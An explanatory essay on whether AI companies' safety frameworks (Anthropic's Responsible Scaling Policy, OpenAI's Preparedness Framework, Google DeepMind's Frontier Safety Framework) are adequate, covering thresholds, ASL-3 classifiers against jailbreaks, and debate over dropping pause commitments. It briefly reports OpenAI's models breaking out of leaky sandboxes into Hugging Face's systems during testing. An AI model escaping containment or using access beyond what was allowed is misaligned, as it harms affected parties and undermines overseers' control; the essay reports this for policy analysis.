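# Are AI companies' safety plans adequate for an early stage of development?

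## What the companies' safety plans contain

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for checking its most capable models for severe dangers and responding to any it finds. These frameworks cover help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI that speeds up the development of further AI. Several also cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Companies mostly handle more ordinary harms in other policies.

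Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its safety plan the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework. "Frontier" means at or near the highest level of capability of the time. The companies wrote the earliest of these plans voluntarily and still choose most of their contents, but some governments, including California's, have begun to require large developers to publish one.

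### How a framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found nine recurring parts: capability thresholds, protection of the model against theft, limits on its use, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, tests that bring out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

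The if-then commitment ties most of these parts together. It is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place". Looking back on its first policy, Anthropic (2026) described such commitments as a way to handle risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly afterwards. A company can decide beforehand what would count as the ability to help someone build a weapon, and what it would then be obliged to do to protect the public, without having to predict when a model will gain that ability.

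A safety plan starts with a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. For example, the model might give a person with an undergraduate science degree sustained, expert help in growing and releasing a pathogen. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes possible and stronger safeguards are required. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes OpenAI's biological thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without a human.

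The companies measure a model's assistance against different baselines. Researchers use the word uplift for how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than without it. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. An old, fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as each new model becomes commonplace. If the baseline moves with the market, a company measures only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what rival models and other tools already make possible.

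The companies then test their models, usually running cheap tests before expensive ones. According to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the three best-known frameworks, OpenAI starts with automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous ability. A model that scores high enough goes on to a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human testers to extract harmful help, or laboratory studies by outside groups. OpenAI's biological tests follow the five stages of making a biological weapon: idea, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Google DeepMind sets alert levels meant to go off before a model reaches a threshold.

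A weak test is dangerous because a model that needs a closer look can pass it. For this reason, Anthropic also tested versions of its models without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, assuming that a thief could remove that training. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing.

When a company's model reaches a threshold, its plan calls for safeguards, which are any measures that lower risk. Some control how the model is used, through filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of accounts, and restriction of risky functions to vetted customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without filters. Companies often grade this protection on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic noted that RAND itself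 considers the top grade, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". To guard against a model that misbehaves on its own, companies rely on monitoring, limits on what the model can reach, and evidence about its tendencies. *All the labs AI safety plans* found that all three frameworks, as they stood in 2025, gave less attention to this danger than to misuse by people.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. In principle, the company compares it with its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and proceeds only if the residual risk is smaller. A risk tolerance is most useful when expressed as the probability of harm of a given severity. An invented example is "no more than one chance in 100,000 per year that our models contribute to an event that kills a thousand people".

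The companies have mainly described acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google DeepMind (2025) described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". None of these phrases sets an amount, so each company decides how much risk is too much when it is deciding whether to release, which is when the commercial pressure to do so is greatest. In practice, capability thresholds largely take the place of a number, because where a company sets them and which safeguards it attaches show roughly how much risk it is prepared to accept.

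Under these plans, company insiders make the safety decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates the evidence and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of the board. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison give conditions for holding back a release if safeguards are not ready, and eight give conditions for halting development. Some of these conditions are much firmer than others. In early 2025, for example, Google DeepMind wrote only that it "might" put a model on hold.

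### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the concept behind these plans in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on December 18. Google DeepMind published the first version of its plan on May 17, 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of present-day models.

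In the same month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish a framework. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The eight signatories not on the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax, which joined later.

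The figure of twelve makes the industry look somewhat better than it is, because METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks published by Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. An if-then commitment needs a threshold to define when the company must act. Cohere and NVIDIA also give more weight to risks in particular fields of use, such as discriminatory outputs, than to catastrophic risks.

The three companies with the longest record have revised their frameworks repeatedly. The newest published versions in December 2026 appear to be the following.

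| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025), under revision | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Risk areas | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research together with misalignment |
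| Thresholds | One for each danger above | "High" and "Critical" in each area | "Critical Capability Levels", plus "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Leadership, with a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee | Internal governance bodies |
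| If safeguards are not ready | Firm promise to delay only in two scenarios, both dependent on competitors | No release at "High"; safeguards already during development at "Critical" | A hold is possible (early 2025 wording) |

Anthropic's column reflects a February 2026 rewrite, in which the company separated what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its list of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. OpenAI, by contrast, has already used its highest level for cyberattack risk. In *Path to Astra*, on September 1, 2026, it rated a model "Critical" for the first time, because with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

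The current version of Google DeepMind's safety plan, dated April 17, 2026, is the fourth listed in the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin and the reliance on internal judgment largely unchanged.

OpenAI's plan is harder to describe because the company is reportedly rewriting it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still in force, and OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of a second document, issued in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The breach was a July incident in which OpenAI's own models, while being tested, got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

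No replacement seems to have appeared, but OpenAI's practice has changed. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. Readers therefore have to piece together OpenAI's rules at the end of 2026 from several documents, the central one about twenty months old.

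### One case: Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its if-then commitments to Claude Opus 4. The company's policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set that Anthropic had not yet needed for any model. The relevant threshold for ASL-3 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

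Anthropic had to do a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than earlier ones. It defined that as a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of later improvements. *All the labs AI safety plans* describes four parts of the assessment: Anthropic's staff mapped who could misuse the model and how, tested it for risky abilities, had skilled users try to get harmful help from it, and informally forecast whether it would cross a threshold before the next assessment.

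*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, for example, the biological tests on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They included trials of how much novices benefited from access to the model, tasks that measured whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions called LAB-Bench.

Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, and it counted a model as above a threshold if it could not make that case. Claude Opus 4 was counted as above because Anthropic could no longer show that the model was unable to guide a novice to a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

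So the company switched on ASL-3. The most visible change was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) still hosts the design it planned in October 2024, which had four layers:

- Access controls adjust the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted laboratory can do work that the filters would otherwise stop.
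- Real-time classifiers score an answer while the model is still producing it.
- Slower monitoring runs afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response process deals with jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, and retrains the classifiers against them.

Anthropic described these plans as non-binding, but the protections it listed under the ASL-3 name in its 2026 policy closely resemble them. Those protections are classifiers, access controls with exemptions for trusted users, and continuous searching for jailbreaks.

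The security half of ASL-3 called for strong protection of the model weights against attackers other than states. On May 14, 2025, the same month ASL-3 was activated, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Previously it had excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and state-compromised. The timing invites suspicion, but Anthropic's stated reason was that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak would bring about more easily than a theft. That is a reasonable argument about novices seeking weapons, though the change does make the standard easier to meet.

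In 2026, Anthropic considered ASL-3 a practical success because it had put the safeguards in place alone, at reasonable cost, and some other developers had adopted similar classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system meant to find jailbreaks for the chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had been met. The question about the threshold remained open. Newer models passed most of the quick biological tests, and Anthropic wrote of a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

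### Three meanings of "adequate"

Was this an adequate response? The answer depends on a word that people in the debate use in at least three ways.

A plan can be adequate in terms of absolute risk, meaning that a company that follows it will keep the chance of catastrophe low, regardless of the state of the science or what its competitors do. Anthropic made this type of promise in 2025, when it said it would hold risks below acceptable levels.

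"Adequate for an early stage" can also mean that a plan is as good as current knowledge allows. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks, are an example. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal to build towards and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One can accept that as a fair account of the state of the art and still find the resulting risk too high.

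People also call a plan adequate when it suffices for today's models. The ASL-3 filters may well have been adequate for Claude Opus 4 in this sense, either because they worked or because the model was less dangerous than Anthropic feared. But the same plan can become inadequate when a more capable model arrives.

Much of the disagreement over safety frameworks comes from switching between these meanings of "adequate". Pointing out that the plans are first versions in a young field responds to the criticism that the companies could have written better plans with what they knew, but not to the objection that the risk is too high. If current models pose limited risk, the objection about risk is answered for now, but it is unclear for how long.

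## The case that unfinished plans suit a young field

Defenders of the current safety plans point out that a company has to choose safeguards for models that nobody has built yet. Anthropic faced this problem in September 2023, when it wrote the first such plan. It loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous microbes, but noted that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher AI levels describe systems that do not. Anthropic called the task "building the airplane while flying it". It set out safeguards for its current models and for the next level up, and promised to define each later level by the time it reached the one below. It warned that its early guesses about those later levels would probably differ greatly from the final version.

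Waiting until the dangers are clear is not a good option either. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* (2023) compares AI to a car industry in which any new model might unexpectedly have a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case for treating such a plan as a first version. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewrite that produced the third version of its policy in February 2026. In an essay he published the same day as that version, speaking for himself rather than the company, he argued that nobody can specify good safeguards for models several generations away and that a wrong commitment can do real harm. He concluded that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals, report publicly on its progress, and revise the plan as it learns. Karnofsky was defending his employer and his own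 work, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but much of the essay is about what he now thinks he got wrong.

### What the policies were for

Karnofsky describes three goals he had in 2023. One was to create pressure inside companies. If a company has said publicly that a model with a certain ability is unsafe without a certain safeguard, its staff will work hard to have the safeguard ready, because falling short would be embarrassing. Another was to give governments something to build on, since lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. He also hoped to build agreement about the risks by linking tests of a model's abilities to specific ways it could cause a catastrophe.

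None of these goals needs an unbreakable promise, and Karnofsky says that getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a central aim. The founding document, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), partly supports him. METR, then called ARC Evals, presented the policies as a first step that companies could take by themselves. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not want them to replace regulation. But it also listed readiness to pause among the key components of a good policy. For the most extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it suggested that a company might commit to pausing indefinitely.

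METR foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones pressed ahead, and it suggested an escape clause. A company could continue without adequate safeguards if it believed that its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe and the danger was immediate rather than hypothetical.

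Karnofsky now thinks this clause rested on a mistaken assumption. He and METR had imagined a single line that a company would know it was crossing. They expected the line to come early enough that companies were not yet imposing much risk, but late enough that a campaign for government action could succeed. Anthropic instead found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", unable to show that the risk was either low or high. He expects that a company declaring an emergency on such evidence would look alarmist and change nothing.

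### How the old policy worked inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's most favourable example is resistance to misuse, which he calls a partial success. The old policy required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for anyone seeking chemical or biological weapons, and he believes the company would not have got so far without something like it. Researchers gave priority to classifiers that block such requests largely because of this requirement. Engineers then had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked and decide which customers deserved an exemption, while partner companies that offered Claude had to apply the same rules. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous, but a written, public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is still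 unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

He also saw a benefit in having to explain the safeguards publicly. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, its staff wrote a report explaining why they thought the protections were good enough, and writing it showed them the weak points. Later, when someone proposed loosening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. The change was still allowed, but staff needed a reason they could defend in public.

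The policy had a mixed effect on information security. It pushed Anthropic to expand its security work and to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems, which slows theft because weights are very large files. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky regards such protection as unrealistic in the time available. If the standard didn't require it, he believes Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without the new limits.

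Preparation for the higher levels went badly. Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally took them to require protection against state-backed attackers. By early 2026 the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security that quickly, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could either work on unlikely solutions, probably wasting their effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

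The higher levels also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would oblige it to stop or slow down alone. That would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do the public little good. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model lacked the ability or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

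This is one insider's recollection, and outsiders cannot check it. It is still useful evidence, because an employee has little to gain from admitting that something was pushing the company's risk assessments towards a convenient answer. The admission also helps critics who think companies should not assess themselves. Without the threat of a pause, a company has one less reason to underrate a model's dangers, but wanting to sell the model still gives it other reasons to do so.

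### The argument against binding commitments

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that a rigid commitment is valuable if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, because it makes the wrong decision harder later on. If they guessed badly, it makes the right decision harder, and this will happen more often the less anyone knows about what future models will need.

Karnofsky expects a bad commitment to do damage in several ways. The people who carry out a safety policy are often those who care most about safety, so a badly chosen requirement takes them away from more important work. Employees who think a rule is unreasonable tend to satisfy its letter and ignore its purpose. And if a rule is very burdensome but reduces risk only slightly, people may turn against safety policies in general. Karnofsky therefore looks for the largest reduction in risk for a given burden on the business.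 He says he does this because he expects it to reduce risk more in the end, and that he would think differently if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power.

On this view, a good goal is one that people can reach if they try hard. Karnofsky says he runs five kilometres faster when he aims for his personal record than when he aims for the world record.

Anthropic's earlier revisions give the argument some support, since the company set several details early and later found reasons to change them. The changelog in the third version of its policy records that in October 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring a full round of tests every three months, because the schedule had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between its models and the next threshold, judging that the science could not justify a precise number. The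 first policy had required ASL-3 safeguards for models that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own, but Anthropic decided that these signs did not call for such strict ones.

A sceptic would reply that each of these changes also made the policy easier to satisfy, and that Anthropic supplied the reasons itself. A more awkward change came in March 2025, two months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when it dropped its promise to define each level's tests by the time it reached the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally emerge in neat groups. That may be true, but the promise had been the company's original answer to the problem of foresight.

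Karnofsky's success story also complicates his case. Anthropic built its defences against jailbreaks under the old policy, when it was supposed to hold a model back if they were not ready. He believes most of the pressure came from a public goal that the leadership supported, and little from the threat of delay. Since both were present, it is impossible to tell from this episode which one led Anthropic to build the defences. He accepts that it is an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful as the old commitments.

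### What changed in the third version

Under its old policy, Anthropic used one list of thresholds and safeguards to describe what would make AI safe, assess risks, and decide what to do next. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has a separate document or section for each purpose.

Anthropic now publishes a table that sets its recommendations for how the whole industry could keep catastrophic risk low beside what it plans to do alone. The gap between the two is often wide. For example, if an AI model could help a moderately resourced group with expert backing create a weapon far deadlier than past pandemics, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model will not significantly raise the chance of such a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to the second-highest grade on RAND's scale. Anthropic itself promises protections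 at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plan is wider for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For these models, Anthropic recommends safeguards strong enough to stop misuse by leading states and even by a company's own chief executive. Its own plan includes experimental security projects, regular tests of the model's tendencies, and full records of its AI development that other AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour.

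The second new element is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) and policy. Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will grade its progress publicly. One goal is to publish proposals for laws that become stricter as the risk increases. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one simply because it fell short.

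Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its public models, as well as any internal models that pose significant extra risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because rivals' models already pose high risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. It must get an outside review only if the report covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and the report's public version leaves out important information.

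The largest change concerns what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

| | Normal rule | What changes because of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Be prepared to pause | The company may continue if rivals pose an unacceptable risk and other remedies have failed, but must say openly that its work is unsafe |
| Anthropic's first version, 2023 | Pause development or delay release | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
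| Anthropic's second version, 2024–25 | Do not train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones; it would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic's third version, 2026 | No general promise to pause | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk |

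In 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back new releases, if its safeguards fell behind. A footnote added that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. In 2026 it wrote of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do so or if it is clearly ahead.

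Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and the promise lapses once the company no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Karnofsky himself expects these clauses about competitors to do little good or harm. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may consider pausing in other circumstances too, but did not oblige it to pause.

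Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and weakened only its promises about future safeguards. But those promises are what matter to critics who worry mainly about future models.

### The people who relied on the old promise

Many readers had understood the earlier policy as a firm commitment to stop. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate takes place. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models against state-backed hackers.

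Anthropic's public statements in 2023 encouraged this reading. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, the company said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part. The introductory article *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described such policies as "pauses done right". Mowshowitz had drawn the same conclusion in an earlier post, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, where he offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an acceptable alternative name.

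Anthropic can point out that it never called its policy final. When it announced the first version, it wrote that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". Karnofsky adds that METR's proposal and every version of the policy left some way out if competitors did not follow. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he denies that loosening a commitment is dishonourable in itself. He thinks people should ask whether the new rules are better.

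The evidence supports the critics' view of what a reasonable reader would have believed. A warning that details will change does not prepare readers for the removal of the central promise, and an emergency exception is very different from a rule that depends on competitors from the start. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, concedes much of this. He says the company's early text and many employees' remarks made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved to be, that this showed poor judgment, and that he was among those at fault. He still considers the third version a substantial improvement.

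Several of the harshest critics agree that Anthropic should have abandoned the old policy. Habryka calls it unworkable and says the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to announce the change early than to break the rules quietly later. They disagree with Karnofsky about what consequences Anthropic should face for the change. Mowshowitz argues that the only thing enforcing the old commitments was the prospect that people would be angry if the company broke them.

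That point matters for the new policy because Karnofsky expects embarrassment to keep Anthropic working towards its Roadmap. If outsiders readily excuse a company for dropping a public promise, it has less reason to fear missing a public goal. But if they punish every revision regardless of merit, companies will learn to promise very little. Both sides have identified a real danger, so outsiders have to judge each change by its content and by what the company had led people to expect.

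Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, raised another objection, suggesting that people had used Anthropic's promise to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Thomas replied that the purpose had been to show that if-then commitments worked, so that governments could put them into law. Precise thresholds turned out to be very hard to set years in advance, and he thought it better to discover this in a voluntary policy than in a law that would be hard to change. His reply is a good example of the case for first versions, but it does little to answer the objection if the best time to legislate was during the experiment.

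### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky acknowledges that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Roadmap and Risk Reports but doesn't ensure that they will be any good, and another company could copy the wording and publish something empty. To prevent this, he relies on outsiders comparing companies' reports. If Anthropic publishes serious ones, its competitors will feel pressure to improve theirs. He admits that the strength of this pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

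Mowshowitz reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on transparency but feared a "frog-boiling" effect. A fixed threshold gives a company a point at which to stop and think. If the company only describes its risks in one report after another, the danger could grow gradually without ever prompting it to stop.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They compare three courses open to Anthropic. It could have kept its promise and paused, which in its view would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They prefer the last course, partly because they already doubted that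 Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the information about internal models, which no other leading company was then providing in a structured way.

They approve but raise objections that Karnofsky's argument does not fully resolve. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to leave out of its reports. Other companies may treat the change as permission to weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent. And Anthropic could have made firmer commitments without giving up much, for example by promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability.

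These suggestions show a limit to the case against binding commitments. Karnofsky's examples show the harm of promising a particular technical result, such as security against a hostile state, years before anyone knows how to achieve it. A promise about staffing or board approval requires much less foresight. A company can reasonably say that it doesn't yet know what safeguards a future model will need, but it could probably still say how many people will work on the question or who must approve the model's release.

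Karnofsky writes that neither the old policy nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis, and he agrees that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. He is therefore defending the plans as the best that one company can do with the knowledge and political support available, which could still leave a level of risk that most people would reject. Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be doing more to push for stronger rules.

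## The case that current risks do not yet justify heavier measures

Someone can believe that only regulation will keep the risk low and still think it is too early for the heaviest kind. Heavier measures are steps beyond current practice, such as mandatory approval before release, enforced pauses, or security able to resist leading states. The argument for holding off on them has four premises:

1. Current models cannot cause a catastrophe, or they add little to what people can already do.
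2. Abilities grow gradually enough to give warning before models become much more dangerous.
3. Heavier measures are costly, and adopting them now may entrench the wrong rules.
4. Companies and governments can adopt them in time once the warning comes.

Few defenders state all four premises, but the conclusion depends on each of them. If the first is false, the danger is already here and there is no reason to wait. If abilities can jump, a harmless model may have a dangerous successor with no sign in between. If heavier measures imposed little burden and were easy to reverse, it would make sense to adopt them even against a small risk. And a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. If warning signs appear twelve months before the danger, but a licensing law takes eighteen months to pass and take effect, waiting fails even when the other three premises are true.

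The premises are matters of degree, so someone who thinks an enforced pause would be ruinous will tolerate more danger before supporting one. The argument also depends on the assumption that heavier measures would work, which some opponents of those measures doubt.

### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known defender of the first two premises. In a September 2026 lecture in Paris, he called large language models very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). These are the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn mainly by predicting the next words in a text. According to the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule Over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026), he added in Seoul on October 12 that AI improves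 gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take over. He thought that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

LeCun has an interest in the matter, since he heads a company, AMI Labs, and promotes a rival design meant to model the physical world. He said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. That exception weakens his case, because breaking into computers is a software skill and much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming. A model could be dangerous in both areas without understanding the physical world as a person does.

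LeCun's position did not soften after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he considers such incidents "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". That may be a good reply to anyone who sees the breach as a machine rebellion, but it is less reassuring about the companies' safety plans, because employees of a company with such a plan built the sandboxes.

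Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that current systems are too unreliable for the power people are giving them, and that they could contribute to a catastrophe through new pathogens, attacks on infrastructure, or disinformation that starts a war. He doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but he wants developers to pause until their systems are trustworthy, and he supports a public boycott to bring this about.

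Marcus says he was already comparing these systems to bulls in a china shop four years ago, so his view of the technology has hardly changed. But he says he has lost faith in government since 2023, when he testified optimistically to the US Senate. Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus called self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient in October. His position shows that a person can think poorly of current AI without accepting the first premise, because unreliable machines can also do great harm.

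Tests also cannot fully establish that a model is safe. When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the testers learn only that it failed with their prompts, tools and time limit. Someone else may get the same model to do more a month later. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" is a milder version of this problem.

Defenders can answer that public use is also a test, and a larger one. The Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Astra had been in public use for three weeks without serious trouble. Astra had drawn one user a schematic of a jet engine, but building the engine would still require a factory, staff and practical knowledge that no text contains. A novice with instructions for a biological weapon faces the same obstacles. These obstacles protect much less against cyberattacks, which need no factory, and three weeks is a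 short time in which to observe a rare kind of disaster.

### Marginal risk

The first premise has a fallback. Even if a model is dangerous, releasing it may make little difference to what people can already do.

Suppose that one in 10,000 people who try to make a certain toxin would succeed with books and the internet, and that one company's freely available model raises this to three in 10,000. A second company has a new model that would give them the same odds. The marginal risk of releasing the second model is close to zero, because would-be poisoners could use the first one instead. Withholding it would lose the second company revenue and deprive honest users of something useful.

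This reasoning is sound for one company that takes its rivals' behaviour as given, but every company can use it at once. If five companies offer equivalent models, each can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though the risk is three times what it would be if all five held back.

The reasoning also allows risk to build up in small steps. If each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the best model already available, each developer can call its own increase negligible. But after ten such releases, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Measuring against a fixed baseline, as some of the frameworks do, shows the total increase, though a company still has to decide what to do once its competitors have passed the baseline.

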